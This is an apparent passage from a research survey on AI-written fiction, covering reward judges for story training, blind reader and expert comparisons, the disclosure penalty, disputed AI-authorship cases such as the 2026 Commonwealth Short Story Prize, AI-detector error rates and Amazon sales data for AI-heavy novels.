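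Most projects use a trained judge to reward quality. *Rewarding Creativity* describes a judge trained to explain its preferences before choosing, and reports that a writing model trained with it beat Gemini 2.5 Pro on overall story quality. That judge agreed with people 68% of the time. The writing model also learns the judge's mistakes, so a judge that is good enough to compare finished stories may still be a poor choice for training.

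*POLARIS* (2026) notes that such judges also often give only a single score or preference, which makes it hard to tell what has improved. To train with fewer resources, it used a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, with 1,388 prompts and stories from 100 published anthologies, on four graphics processors. *UniCreative* (2026) uses no human-written reference stories. Both try to improve a model's writing in general, and both still need a judge of quality.

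*Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation* (2025) proposes a more checkable task, in which a model predicts the next chapter of an existing book. Since the real chapter is available, a program could measure how much the model's plan for the chapter raises the probability of the author's actual text:

reward = log p(real chapter | story so far, plan) − log p(real chapter | story so far).

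A plan that anticipates the author's choices would earn a positive reward without anyone having to rate the prose. But the author's chapter is only one of many good ways to continue the story, so a plan for a better chapter could score badly.

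## How do readers and experts judge fiction written by AI?

In blind tests, general readers often prefer short passages by AI to passages by skilled writers. Trained writers strongly preferred human work when the models had only been given instructions. They slightly preferred the AI's work once researchers had trained a model on the books of the author it was imitating. Nearly all this evidence comes from texts of a few pages at most, so it is a weak guide to how people would judge a whole novel.

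### A creativity test from 2023

In *Art or Artifice?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues (2023) asked eight creative writing experts what makes a short story creative, and turned their answers into 14 yes-or-no tests. Ten other experts then applied the tests to 48 stories averaging 1,400 words, with three experts assessing each story. The stories came in groups of four with the same plot, one by a professional writer and one each by ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3.

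The professionals' stories passed 84.7% of the tests, or about 12 of the 14. Among the models, Claude's stories did best with 30%, about four tests, and ChatGPT's did worst with 9%, about one. The experts often disagreed about individual tests but agreed much better about how many tests a story passed overall. Literary professionals both wrote and applied the tests, so the scores partly measure how well a story suited their taste. All three models are now very old.

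### Prompted and fine-tuned models against trained writers

A larger experiment two years later gave the models more help. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) used 28 writers, nearly all of them graduates or students of leading American master's programmes in creative writing. Each wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of well-known authors such as Margaret Atwood and Han Kang. For each passage, the writers received 20 samples of the author's work, a description of the style and a detailed account of what should happen. They earned $75 per passage and had no time limit. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions and together covered all 50 authors in the study.

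The researchers also fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o for each of 30 living authors. They bought each author's complete works, cut them into passages of 250 to 650 words, and had GPT-4o describe what happened in each passage. Then they trained that author's copy to turn each description back into the original passage. They left out the passages the test was based on, so the model could not simply have memorised the answer.

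The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers compared pairs of passages, one written by a human and one by AI, without knowing which was which. The writers never judged their own work. In some comparisons, the judges chose the better-written passage. In others, they also saw the author's original passage and chose which of the two was closer to its style. The table shows how often readers chose the AI's passage, with the odds ratio in brackets.

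| Judges | Question | Prompted models | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | Better written | 27% (0.13) | 58% (1.87) |
| Trained writers | Closer in style | 29% (0.16) | 74% (8.16) |
| General readers | Better written | 57% (1.82) | 70% (5.42) |
| General readers | Closer in style | 51% (1.06) | 80% (16.65) |

The odds ratios can make the preferences look larger than they are. They divide the odds of choosing the AI's passage by the odds of choosing the human's. If readers choose the AI's passage with probability p, then

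odds ratio = (p / (1 − p))².

At p = 0.8, the odds are 4 to 1 for the AI's passage and 1 to 4 for the human's, so the odds ratio is 16. The percentages for fine-tuned models come from Chakrabarty and colleagues, and those for prompted models are calculated from the odds ratios with this formula.

The trained writers modestly preferred the fine-tuned model's prose. The 95% confidence interval for how often they chose it runs from about 52% to 63%. This was still a large increase, because they had chosen the prompted models' prose only about a quarter of the time.

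The two conditions differed in more than fine-tuning, as the prompted passages came from three models and covered 20 more authors, so Chakrabarty and colleagues also compared the results for each author that appeared in both. With fine-tuning, the AI's share of wins rose by a median of 13 percentage points for quality and 34 for style, which suggests that the training caused much of the change. These figures combine both groups of judges, and general readers supplied most of the judgements.

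Part of the improvement seems to have come from removing clichés. The trained writers tended to like a prompted passage less when an AI-text detector rated it as more machine-like, and cliché density accounted for about 16% of that effect. After fine-tuning, the effect of clichés was too small to distinguish from zero.

The task suited the fine-tuned model, which had trained on an author's complete works, whereas the human writers received 20 samples and had to write in someone else's voice. Its success at matching style is therefore less surprising than its success on quality. Neither the model nor the writers had to invent much, because their instructions included the events of the passage. A model fine-tuned on one author is also closer to a specialised system such as AlphaStar than to a general model, although anyone with the books and a modest budget could make one.

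### What the two groups looked for

In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) looked at the reasons people gave for their choices in this experiment. General readers mostly mentioned flow, clarity and organisation, and often said a passage was easier to follow. The trained writers discussed the narrator's voice, the characters' inner lives, imagery and sentence structure, and how these served the passage's meaning.

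General readers also agreed very little with each other. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.08 on the quality of prompted passages and 0.12 on fine-tuned ones. The trained writers' agreement was 0.41 and 0.67. Their near-even split on the fine-tuned passages therefore came from largely agreeing that the AI had written the better passage in some pairs and the human in others, not from guessing.

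Chakrabarty and Dhillon later interviewed 21 of the writers about their preference for passages written by AI. Many had lost confidence in their ability to recognise good writing, and some now valued a writer's intentions and process more than the finished prose. This change in values is understandable, but it changes the standard after the result is known.

### Can readers tell the difference?

*The AI vs authors results! (part 2)* (Lawrence, 2025) describes an informal public test that a fantasy novelist ran on his blog in August 2025. He and three other novelists, who had together sold about 15 million books, each wrote a demon story of about 350 words, and ChatGPT wrote four more. Readers guessed who had written each story and rated it. About 3,000 people voted on the first story, and 1,129 rated the last.

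The majority guessed correctly whether ChatGPT or a novelist had written three of the stories, guessed wrongly on three, and was undecided on two. ChatGPT's stories had a higher average rating than the novelists', and one of ChatGPT's was rated highest. In a similar test two years earlier, the novelists had done better overall.

An average score can hide readers who are good at telling AI stories from human ones. *How I tell human and AI flash fiction apart* is by a reader who reports identifying all eight stories correctly and with confidence. But the chance of doing that by guessing at random is 1 in 256, so about four of 1,129 guessers would get every story right.

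The test was also easier for ChatGPT than writing a novel would be. Lawrence notes that the novelists usually write long series and that AI is best at very short fiction. *AIs can beat human fiction writers*, a critical reading of the eight stories, argues that ChatGPT was much better at understanding story structure than at filling it with coherent events, but that several of the human entries were also weak.

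The New York Times ran a quiz with many more participants in March 2026. According to Chakrabarty and colleagues, more than 86,000 readers compared human and AI passages, and 54% preferred the AI's. With so many readers, chance in who voted can't explain the lead, but the quiz had only five pairs of passages, and five different pairs might have given a different result. Ludditus' *I might not be human, after all* shows that only three of the pairs were labelled as fiction, while the others were science writing and poetry.

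The choice of passages also matters. mleddy's *AI or Humans?* (2026) points out that Claude chose the human passages and then wrote its own versions of them. Claude therefore had strong writing to work from, and the human authors did not get to choose their best work. FlowingData's *AI or human writing passages* (2026) adds that longer work would probably favour people, because it requires a sustained coherence that such short pieces don't.

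Of these comparisons, only the quiz might have used a model from 2026. The controlled experiments used models from 2024 or earlier, so their results probably understate how well current models write when given only a prompt.

### What happens when readers know

Readers normally know, or think they know, who wrote a text, but in blind tests they aren't told. To measure the effect of that knowledge, researchers give everyone the same text and change only what they say about its author.

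In *Art-ificial Intelligence* (2023), readers gave poems lower ratings for creativity, quality and enjoyment after learning that AI had helped produce them. The effect was small, accounting for less than 1% of the variation in ratings. *How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect the Perceptions of Writing?* (2024) found that readers rated stories and essays lower on all five measures when they learned that ChatGPT had generated some of the content. Readers also rated stories lower for organisation and creativity when they learned that ChatGPT had only edited them.

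The largest study is Raj, Berg and Seamans' *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, with 16 experiments and 27,491 participants between March 2023 and June 2024. Telling readers that AI had written or helped to write a text lowered their ratings by 6.2% on average, according to the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*. Readers seemed to regard the work as less authentic. The researchers could not reliably reduce the effect by changing the story's point of view, describing the AI in more human terms or presenting the work as a collaboration.

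A smaller experiment seems at first to contradict this result. In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) gave 254 readers one of two stories of about 200 words, both written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average rating was 4.52 among readers who saw Claude named as the author, 4.72 among those who saw the name of an invented American writer, and 4.37 among those who saw no author. The differences could easily be due to chance.

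But readers rated the story about 4% lower with Claude's name than with the human name, which is close to the 6.2% in the larger study. Todasco and Cesare had too few participants to detect an effect of that size reliably, so their result doesn't show that the effect has disappeared. They did find that readers imagined far less work when the story carried Claude's name, with a typical estimate of six minutes of writing, compared with 148 for the invented author. Readers who imagined more work tended to enjoy the story more.

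A drop of around 5% is small enough that a well-liked story could remain popular after readers learned that a machine wrote it. But these experiments measured ratings of short texts, and people might react more strongly when deciding whether to pay for a novel and spend ten hours reading it. Chakrabarty and colleagues did not test whether their readers would still prefer the AI writing after learning that AI wrote it.

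### From 450 words to 300 pages

A 300-page novel has roughly 90,000 words, about 200 times the length of the passages Chakrabarty and colleagues tested. They argue that a short passage isolates the voice and quality a writer must sustain throughout a book. That is a fair reason to test passages, because a writer must be able to write a good page to write a good novel.

But a passage test can't reveal contradictions between chapters, a clever comparison that becomes tiresome when it reappears in the tenth chapter, or an ending that doesn't satisfy the expectations created by the opening. It can also be unfair to human writers, because a quiet page that seems dull on its own may be what the story needs at that point.

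Chakrabarty and colleagues acknowledged that the models of the time could not manage plot, theme and coherence over thousands of words without help, but they expected this to change. They estimated a median cost of $81 per author to fine-tune a model and generate 100,000 words, compared with $25,000 for a trained writer. The $81 excludes the human work of turning the output into a coherent novel.

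Wan and Chen showed that newer systems can produce stories of that length, but only a model assessed theirs. *What Matters in Evaluating Book-Length Stories?* (2025) explains that people rarely assess such long stories because it takes a lot of time and concentration. The study instead analysed what readers had said about books and sorted their comments into eight main topics.

Paying people to compare whole novels would be expensive, but a well-funded laboratory could afford it. In *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026), 15 keen readers compared human and AI translations of excerpts of about 8,000 words. They read each excerpt in full and later went through it again piece by piece, which took about four hours and cost $110 per book. At the same rate, comparing two novels of 100,000 words would take each reader about 50 hours and cost nearly $1,400. The readers preferred the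 human translations overall, but a translator doesn't have to invent the plot, so the result doesn't establish how well AI writes its own fiction.

Researchers do not seem to have run a controlled test in which people read whole machine-written novels. The closest evidence is an anecdote from Lawrence (2025), the novelist who ran the public test. He read an AI-written book that someone had misrepresented to him, and found it tolerable page by page but awful as a whole, because it repeated itself and lost track of its plot. He did not name the book or the model, and one reader's experience in 2025 is a poor guide to what the best systems of late 2026 can do.

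### The Commonwealth Short Story Prize

In 2026 an accusation about the Commonwealth Short Story Prize raised the possibility that AI had impressed expert judges outside an experiment. The prize accepts unpublished stories from across the Commonwealth. According to The Free Press' *Did AI Write This Prizewinning Story?* (2026), readers and five judges reduced 7,806 entries to 200, then 25, then five regional winners. The Caribbean winner was "The Serpent in the Grove", by Jamir Nazir of Trinidad. The literary magazine Granta published the winning stories in May.

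Within days, people on social media claimed that AI had written Nazir's story. Nabeel S. Qureshi, a writer and researcher, was among the first, according to ABP Live's *The Story That May Have Been Written By ChatGPT* (2026). On 18 May, Ethan Mollick, a University of Pennsylvania professor who studies AI, posted that a "100% AI generated story" seemed to have won, according to Global Voices' *The serpent in the code* (2026).

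Some of the evidence was stylistic. In New Statesman's *Art against the machine* (2026), one accuser points to repeated "not X but Y" constructions and comparisons that make little sense, such as "The girl smiled like sunrise over a sink".

The detection software Pangram rated two of the stories as entirely machine-written, Nazir's and the one by John Edward DeMicoli of Malta, the winner for Canada and Europe. It rated the story by Sharon Aruparayil of India, the winner for Asia, as 88% machine-written (Scroll.in lists all three results). For an article in The Atlantic, a Pangram researcher also tested the regional winners of every year since 2012, and the detector flagged none from before 2025. This makes it less likely that Pangram wrongly flags the kind of story that wins this prize, but a detector's score can't prove who wrote a text. In *Write Me a Commonwealth Story*, Kejera (2026)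 objects that such tools are unreliable and biased against people who write "non-standard" English.

KBC's *Commonwealth-winning short story faces allegations of being written by AI* reports that Granta's publisher, Sigrid Rausing, gave Nazir's story to Claude, which answered that it was "almost certainly not produced unaided by a human". Such an answer deserves little weight, because in the novelist's blog test ChatGPT was poor at identifying even the stories it had written itself. Rausing called Granta's tests inconclusive and said that perhaps nobody would ever know.

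Nazir denied using AI and said childhood memories had inspired the story, according to The Week's *AI row casts a shadow over literary prize*. Aruparayil also denied it, and The Independent's *AI scandal engulfs prestigious short story prize* quotes her as saying that only "human hands and eyes" had been on her story. DeMicoli had not replied when KBC published its report, but the Commonwealth Foundation's *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize* (2026) says every shortlisted writer had personally stated that they used no AI.

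The Commonwealth Foundation, which awards the prize, then spent a month reviewing the winning stories. It interviewed all five winners and examined drafts, notes and time-stamped documents, according to its *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update* (2026). It did not use AI detectors, because it was concerned about consent and the ownership of unpublished work. On 22 June it said it was satisfied that "AI was not used to write the winning stories", and at the end of the month it named Nazir the overall winner. Granta ended its partnership with the prize. The foundation stood by its decision but postponed the opening of the 2027 prize to January so it could review the rules, according to The Guardian Nigeria's *Commonwealth Foundation delays entry for 2027 Short Story Prize* (2026).

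Nobody has shown that AI wrote any of the stories, so the case can't count as a literary prize won by AI. Drafts and dated files are better evidence of authorship than style or a detector's score, and only the foundation is known to have examined them. But it was reviewing its own prize, and its statement does not describe what the drafts contained, so outsiders can't check its conclusion. A second prize faced a similar question, and in November a review found "no evidence" that its winner had used generative AI, according to Brittle Paper's *Caine Prize Confirms Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza as 2026 Winner After AI Review* (2026).

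Either at least seven readers, including experienced judges, failed to notice that Nazir's story was machine-written, or people who know AI writing well mistook a human author for a machine. Readers also disagreed about the quality of the prose. Sharma Taylor, the judge for the Caribbean, called Nazir's language "precise yet richly evocative", while critics quoted some of his images as nonsense. But many of those critics had heard the story might be AI-written before they read it, and the label experiments suggest that this alone would have lowered their opinion of it.

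### How much a blind preference is worth

On one reading of this evidence, AI can already write a page as well as skilled writers can. The trained writers in the 2025 experiment had good reason to value human craft, yet they chose the fine-tuned model's prose slightly more often than their colleagues'. Models have improved since. It is hard to argue that a machine can't write a good page when a person supplies the content and the author's complete works.

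The other reading is that a preference in a short blind test is a poor measure of literary worth. General readers often favored passages for being easy to follow, but many admired books are difficult, and readers can come to value that difficulty. *Hot take problems with AI prose* gives an example from the New York Times quiz, whose closing text presented a sentence from Cormac McCarthy's *Blood Meridian* as clunky. The critic thought it was perhaps the strongest sentence in any of the passages.

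A forced choice also records which passage a reader prefers but not how strongly. Suppose six readers in ten slightly prefer the AI's story, while the other four love the human's story and would recommend it to friends. The AI wins the test 6–4, but the human's story may sell more copies and be remembered longer.

These objections matter less for the survey's best-seller milestone than for the Marcus–Brundage wager. Books reach the best-seller list by pleasing general readers, who already favoured AI prose when the models were given only a prompt. The wager requires whole books good enough for a Pulitzer jury, and the expert judges in these experiments were not asked to read whole books.

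## Has a book written by AI become a best-seller?

No book known to be written by AI has reached the New York Times best-seller list. On Amazon, some self-published novels that a detector rates as partly or largely machine-written sell very well. The most successful one in a recent sample took in $643,000 in a year. In France, a novel led the sales charts in autumn 2026 while its author denied accusations that AI had written it. Whether any of these books counts depends on what "best-seller" and "written by AI" mean.

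### What counts as a best-seller

The New York Times keeps secret which booksellers report sales for its best-seller list. It marks a title with a dagger when they report many bulk orders, because an author or a company can buy copies to push a book up the list. The list has long excluded e-books that only one retailer sells. Amazon requires self-published authors who join Kindle Unlimited, its subscription library, to sell the e-book nowhere else. A novel could therefore have tens of thousands of readers on Kindle Unlimited and still be ineligible for the list as an e-book.

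An Amazon rank compares a book only with others on the same site and gives recent sales the most weight, so a burst of sales on one day can raise its rank sharply. Revenue over a year is a steadier measure, but outsiders can rarely see it. Revenue figures also usually include Amazon's share of what customers paid.

### What counts as written by AI

At one extreme, a person types a short request and uploads whatever the AI writes. According to Krass in *AI-Assisted Writing*, Bill Johns has put 445 books on Amazon, all written by ChatGPT. He aims to add ten a week, the most Amazon allows, and some of his books have never sold a copy. Other authors supply the plot, choose among several drafts and rewrite the result. At the other extreme, an author writes every sentence and uses AI only for research or to check grammar.

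Amazon requires authors to disclose to the company any text that an AI tool created, even if they edited it heavily afterwards, but not AI help with text they wrote themselves. Amazon does not share this information with customers.

A detector examines only the finished wording. If a novelist spends months planning a book and then has a model write the sentences, the book may score the same as one generated from a one-line prompt. Detector studies therefore estimate how much of the prose a machine wrote, not how much a person contributed to the book's success.

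### A sample of 14,419 novels

The best evidence on sales comes from Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*. One of the "Big Five" publishers gave them daily records for about 500,000 Amazon titles, which account for at least 95% of the e-book copies sold there. They looked at self-published genre fiction, such as romance, fantasy and crime, released between January 2023 and March 2026, and followed its sales until the end of June 2026.

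The researchers first removed books that had never ranked better than 1.5 millionth on Amazon, because such books hardly sell. They then drew 15,000 of the rest at random, roughly in proportion to each genre's share of new releases, without looking at the text. Of these, 14,419 had usable sales data. About 60% of the sample was romance. Buyers were not told whether any of the books contained AI text.

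Chakrabarty and colleagues ran every book, chapter by chapter, through Pangram, the detector that also figured in the dispute over the Commonwealth prize. Pangram splits a text into short windows and labels each one. A book's score is the percentage of windows with any label other than "Human Written", so passages labeled merely AI-assisted presumably count too. The researchers classify a book as having "substantial AI text" if its score is above 25%.

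By that standard, 20.0% of the books had substantial AI text, but they made only 12.1% of sales and 11.3% of revenue in the period up to 90 days after release. Chakrabarty and colleagues also give results for a cutoff of 50%, and subtracting one set of figures from the other allows a finer comparison:

| Share of the text flagged | Share of books | Share of copies sold | Sales per book, relative to the average |
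|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 1.14 |
| Up to 25% | 17.1% | 16.2% | 0.95 |
| 25% to 50% | 5.0% | 4.2% | 0.84 |
| Over 50% | 15.0% | 7.9% | 0.53 |

Books with more than half of their text flagged sold about half as many copies as the average book. Those with 25% to 50% flagged sold much better. This may be because human work on the prose helps sales, but authors who do more of the writing themselves may also have more loyal readers or better marketing.

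Among the 773 books in the sample with the strongest early sales, roughly the top 5%, only 10% had substantial AI text. This figure doesn't measure how many books with substantial AI text appeared on any public best-seller list.

Books with substantial AI text accounted for almost none of the sample's sales in early 2023 and about 20% by the second quarter of 2026. Chakrabarty and colleagues also identified the top 25 sampled books in each genre every week. By mid-2026, books with at least some AI text held roughly 40% of those places.

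The most successful book with substantial AI text sold 80,431 copies in its first 12 months, which brought in the $643,000 mentioned above. The fifteenth most successful brought in at least $220,000, and eight books under a single author name brought in $1.7 million in total. A person may have written up to three-quarters of the text in each of these books, which the study does not identify.

### Did these books take sales from others?

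Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that AI affects the market more through the number of books than through their quality. Between early 2023 and early 2026, the number of books in their catalogue grew 38.3-fold and quarterly revenue grew 8.9-fold. The contrast is smaller than it looks because the catalogue is cumulative. It began with a single quarter's releases, so it would have grown 13-fold over the 13 quarters even at a constant pace of publishing. Most books also sell fewer copies as they age, which holds revenue down.

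It is fairer to compare books over the same period after release. On that measure, revenue per book fell between the 2023 and 2025 releases in six of eight genres. Among books with no AI text, it fell in seven of eight, so poorly selling AI books cannot fully explain the decline. The exception was fantasy, supernatural fiction and horror, where AI text appeared latest and was least common, and where revenue per book for those without AI text rose 35%. This pattern fits the argument that AI books draw readers away from others, but genres differ in many ways, and Chakrabarty and colleagues do not claim to have proved the cause.

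### Borrowed phrases

The same study measured how much of each successful book consists of rare expressions that already exist in other books. An expression counted if it was at least five words long, appeared in no more than five volumes in Google Books, and was absent from a 4.7-trillion-token collection of web text. One example from an AI-heavy book is "The question circled his mind like a vulture".

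Such expressions covered an average of 45.0% of the words in the 50 highest-earning books with substantial AI text, compared with 37.7% in the 50 highest-earning books with none. In 200 novels that had won or been nominated for major literary awards, they covered 19.1%. Among the 200 top-earning books with substantial AI text, coverage rose by 7.6 percentage points for each tenfold increase in revenue. The books without AI text showed no clear trend, but the difference between the two trends could be due to chance (p = 0.063).

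These figures do not show that the models copied particular books. Language models often repeat one another, as the thousands of lighthouse stories showed, so some of the matching volumes in Google Books may be machine-written too. Originality matters much less for this kind of best-seller than for a Pulitzer, and the result suggests that readers of genre fiction will buy books full of familiar phrasing.

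### The wider market for new books

*AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, covers far more of Amazon but examines each book less closely. It estimates that monthly e-book releases, including fiction and non-fiction, rose from about 100,000 in 2022 to more than 300,000 in late 2025. Reimers and Waldfogel also ran 1,000-word previews of 48,193 books through Pangram and counted a book as AI if Pangram did not classify its preview as fully human. The AI share was close to zero until 2022, then rose to 30% in 2023, 45% in 2024 and more than 60% during 2025.

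These shares are much higher than the 20% in the other study because Reimers and Waldfogel counted any amount of AI text, kept books that hardly sell, and included travel guides and computer manuals, where AI is especially common.

Reimers and Waldfogel lacked sales figures for most books, so they used the number of customer ratings instead. AI books had 5.9 ratings on average and human books 81.9. After allowing for category, month of release and the time a book had been on sale, the gap was still 61%. Much of the gap arose because authors whose earlier books had done badly were more likely to use AI. When they compared books by the same author, the gap shrank to between 35% and 40% of its original size. It also narrowed from year to year, apparently because the models were getting better.

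Reimers and Waldfogel examined the 200 most-rated new books in each category each month. If AI were adding many very popular books, these should have become more popular in the categories where releases grew fastest. They found no clear change, although books further down the ranking did become more popular. Individual AI books may still have entered the top 200, and more AI books reached the higher levels of readership in 2025 than in 2023.

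Reimers and Waldfogel calculate that AI books raised consumer surplus, the value readers get from books beyond what they pay, by about 7% in 2025, a small gain given that releases tripled. They also find that established authors published more after 2023. This is consistent with the fall in revenue per book, since an author can release more books and earn less from each.

### What a flagged book proves

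All these percentages, and most of the accusations against individual authors, rely on a detector. The chance that a flagged book is really machine-written depends on the detector's errors and on how common such books are. If p is the share of books that are largely machine-written, s the share of those that the detector catches, and f the share of human books that it flags by mistake, then the proportion of flagged books that are true cases is

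p·s / (p·s + (1 − p)·f).

If 100 of 1,000 books are largely machine-written, a detector might catch 95 of them. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the 900 human-written books, that adds nine, so 95 of the 104 flagged books, or 91%, are largely machine-written. If it wrongly flags 5%, that adds 45, and the share falls to 68%. The table repeats this calculation for a group in which machine-written books are rarer, as they may be among manuscripts by established authors. The last column uses the error rates that Pangram publishes for the version used in the Amazon study, 0.04% for human texts and 0.14% for machine-written ones.

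| Share of books largely machine-written | True cases at 5% false positives | True cases at 1% false positives | True cases at Pangram's published rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 91% | 99.6% |
| 1% | 16% | 49% | 96% |

The published rates come from Pangram's own tests. In an independent comparison of detectors, which Reimers and Waldfogel quote, Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram "maintains near-perfect accuracy across long and medium length texts". As another check, Reimers and Waldfogel's sample included 9,923 books from 2020 to 2022, when almost nobody could have used a language model to write one, and Pangram flagged close to none of them. The rise in detected AI text also closely matches the rise in the number of releases. Pangram helped Reimers and Waldfogel use its tool, but they chose the books.

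A low error rate for short passages can produce a much higher one for whole novels. If a human-written novel has 200 windows and Pangram has a 0.04% chance of wrongly flagging each one, independently of the others, the chance of at least one false flag is 1 − 0.9996²⁰⁰, or about 8%. Some books in the "up to 25%" group may therefore contain no AI text. To put a human-written novel over the 25% line, Pangram would have to wrongly flag more than 50 windows, which is practically impossible if the errors are independent but could happen if the author's style consistently causes false flags.

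Other detectors can be far less stable. The Week's *When bots write books* describes how Antonio Bricio, an aspiring novelist, ran his manuscript through Originality.ai. The program reported 100% confidence that he had used AI, but after he deleted a few sentences, it rated the text 100% human. Andrea Bartz, a successful thriller writer who led a lawsuit against Anthropic over pirated books, was furious when a detector rated her writing as 82% AI-generated.

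### Shy Girl and Daggermouth

Mia Ballard self-published her horror novel *Shy Girl* in February 2025. Hachette published it in Britain that November and planned an American edition for the following spring. In January, readers began to complain online about repetitive phrasing and strange metaphors. According to The Week's *Shy Girl and the ‘uncertain new era’ of AI books*, Max Spero, the founder of Pangram, tested the book, and the result suggested that AI had generated 78% of the text. Author Media's *The Anti AI Jihad Has Begun* (2026) instead gives 78% as the likelihood that AI wrote the book.

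In March 2026, Hachette cancelled the book's American edition and withdrew the British one, a day after the New York Times approached the publisher with evidence of AI use. Ballard denies writing the book with AI. She told the newspaper that an acquaintance she had hired to edit the self-published version had used AI, and that she was taking legal action. Even by her account, the book contained some AI text, so the dispute is mainly about who put it there and how much there was.

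Author Media calls *Shy Girl* a best-seller but gives no sales figures. The British edition had sold 1,800 print copies, according to LiFO's *Το μυθιστόρημα τρόμου «Shy Girl» αποσύρθηκε λόγω υποψιών για χρήση τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, a Greek report based on the New York Times article. The book also had more than 4,900 ratings on Goodreads, averaging 3.52 stars out of five. It found an audience and got past the editors of a major publisher, but these figures do not show that it made a national best-seller list.

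*Daggermouth*, a dystopian romance by H.M. Wolfe, was also self-published before a traditional publisher bought it. NHPR's *Check This Out* (2026) announced the new edition for 28 July 2026, and a British hardback from Tor Bramble came out in June. The Czech broadcaster ČT24's *Hon na čarodějnice* lists Wolfe among several writers facing accusations that a detection program had labelled their fiction as AI-written. Such a label does not prove that AI wrote the book.

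### A disputed best-seller in France

The closest case to a best-seller is *C'était ça ou mourir*, the first novel by Thélyson Orélien, a Canadian writer born in Haiti. It came out in August 2026, won a prize from the French retailer Fnac and was a contender for the Prix Goncourt, France's best-known literary award. In late September an anonymous account on X accused Orélien of using AI. The account belonged to Samuel Fitoussi, a commentator for Le Figaro, who said that the AI detector Pangram had flagged 90% to 100% of every chapter as AI-generated.

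The Goncourt academy removed the novel from its list, saying it was in all likelihood very largely the product of AI. Orélien replied that he had written it alone, from his own wounds and those of other migrants. In October his Quebec publisher, Boréal, said it had found signs of AI use in the data attached to his documents and ended its work with him, according to Philenews' *Το τεχνητό «χέρι» πάνω στο χειρόγραφο*, a Cypriot newspaper column. He still insists that AI did not write a single sentence. The German publisher Rowohlt has since cancelled its translation, according to Entangled Text's *Rowohlt drops Orélien's novel* (2026), a news item from a company that sells AI writing software.

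The accusations did not hurt sales in France. Kommersant's *Нейросеть на главной полке* reported that the novel was leading the country's sales, with more than 18,000 copies sold in a week, more than before the scandal. Some independent bookshops displayed it prominently to support the author, and some critics bought it to judge the accusations for themselves. The book was already selling before the dispute, but its best week was partly due to the publicity.

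Two other novels never went on sale. Fourteen American publishers bid for Jerry Falade's crime novel *Call Me, I'll Hide the Body*, and an imprint of Macmillan agreed to pay more than $2 million. The deal collapsed in July when Falade's agents withdrew their support over concerns about AI. Falade says he used AI only for research and that the cancellation was racially motivated.

In November, Kathryn O'Connor Mertens's agent stopped representing her first novel, *Wild Horse Country*. In The Bookseller's *Author denies allegations she used AI to write book*, Mertens says she has drafts, handwritten notes and research that prove she wrote it. The agent confirmed in a letter to colleagues, which Kathleen Schmidt shared online, that Mertens had supplied eleven drafts and a notebook. Schmidt asked why the detector Pangram had flagged the text when two others had not.

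The bids for Falade's novel show that publishers expected it to sell, but they don't count as sales. Nobody has proved that AI wrote either book.

### Has AI met the survey milestone?

The survey's milestone is fiction "good enough" to reach the New York Times list, and its wording does not rule out human help. On that loose reading, AI has probably met the milestone. The leading AI-heavy novel in the Amazon sample averaged about 1,550 copies a week for a year, and presumably sold far more in its best weeks. A novel that so many people bought is plausibly good enough for the list, whether or not it appeared there.

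On a stricter reading, a general model would have to write the whole book from a short request, with no person selecting or editing the drafts. Nobody has shown that a book with sales on that scale was written this way. Authors who openly let AI do most of the writing have sold far fewer copies per book. Coral Hart, who publishes romances under 21 pen names, released about 200 in one year and sold roughly 50,000 copies, or about 250 per book. She has since told the Guardian that she has written 370 novels with AI, according to Entangled Text.

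Even a proven case would need careful interpretation, because sales depend on more than the text. Romance readers get through many books and often want a familiar kind of story, so an adequate novel has a better chance in romance than in most genres. A subscription such as Kindle Unlimited lets them try an unknown author at no extra cost. Chakrabarty and colleagues suggest that a pen name can build a following simply by releasing books faster than human authors can.

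The number of attempts also matters, because a best-seller that is one of hundreds of attempts is weak evidence that the same model could write another. Of the 2,880 books with substantial AI text in the Amazon sample, at least 15, or about one in 200, took in $220,000 or more in their first year. If every book had the same odds, an author who released 200 of them would have a 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ = 63% chance of at least one such success. The real odds are lower, because the sample left out books that hardly sell. Repeated attempts do not disqualify a best-seller, since traditional publishers also rely on a few successes to pay for many failures.

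## Does skill at these tests go with general capability?

Skill at these tests goes with general capability to some extent. Language models that play games well also tend to do better at reasoning and language tests, and training small models on simple games has improved their mathematics. There is much less evidence about fiction. Even superhuman skill at a game can have large gaps. For example, simple opponents have beaten the strongest Go programs.

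### Do good players also do well elsewhere?

AlphaStar and OpenAI Five can't be tested on mathematics, because they take in only game data and output only game commands. The question therefore makes sense only for general models.

Hu and colleagues compared how eight models ranked on five well-known games with how they ranked on 20 other benchmarks. Rankings on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes into place, correlated with rankings on mathematics and coding. Tetris rankings correlated with those on pattern puzzles, and rankings on Ace Attorney, a courtroom game told mostly in text, correlated with those on language.

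These pairings are plausible, but eight models is a very small sample. Five games and 20 benchmarks give 100 correlations, and with eight models a rank correlation has to reach about 0.74 to be significant at the usual 5% level. About five of the 100 would do so by chance even if the games and benchmarks were unrelated. Hu and colleagues also predicted each game's ranking of the models from their scores in five skills. The predictions correlated with the real ranking at 0.93 for Sokoban and 0.25 for the number puzzle 2048. But a formula with five weights and a constant can fit eight models closely without capturing a real relationship.

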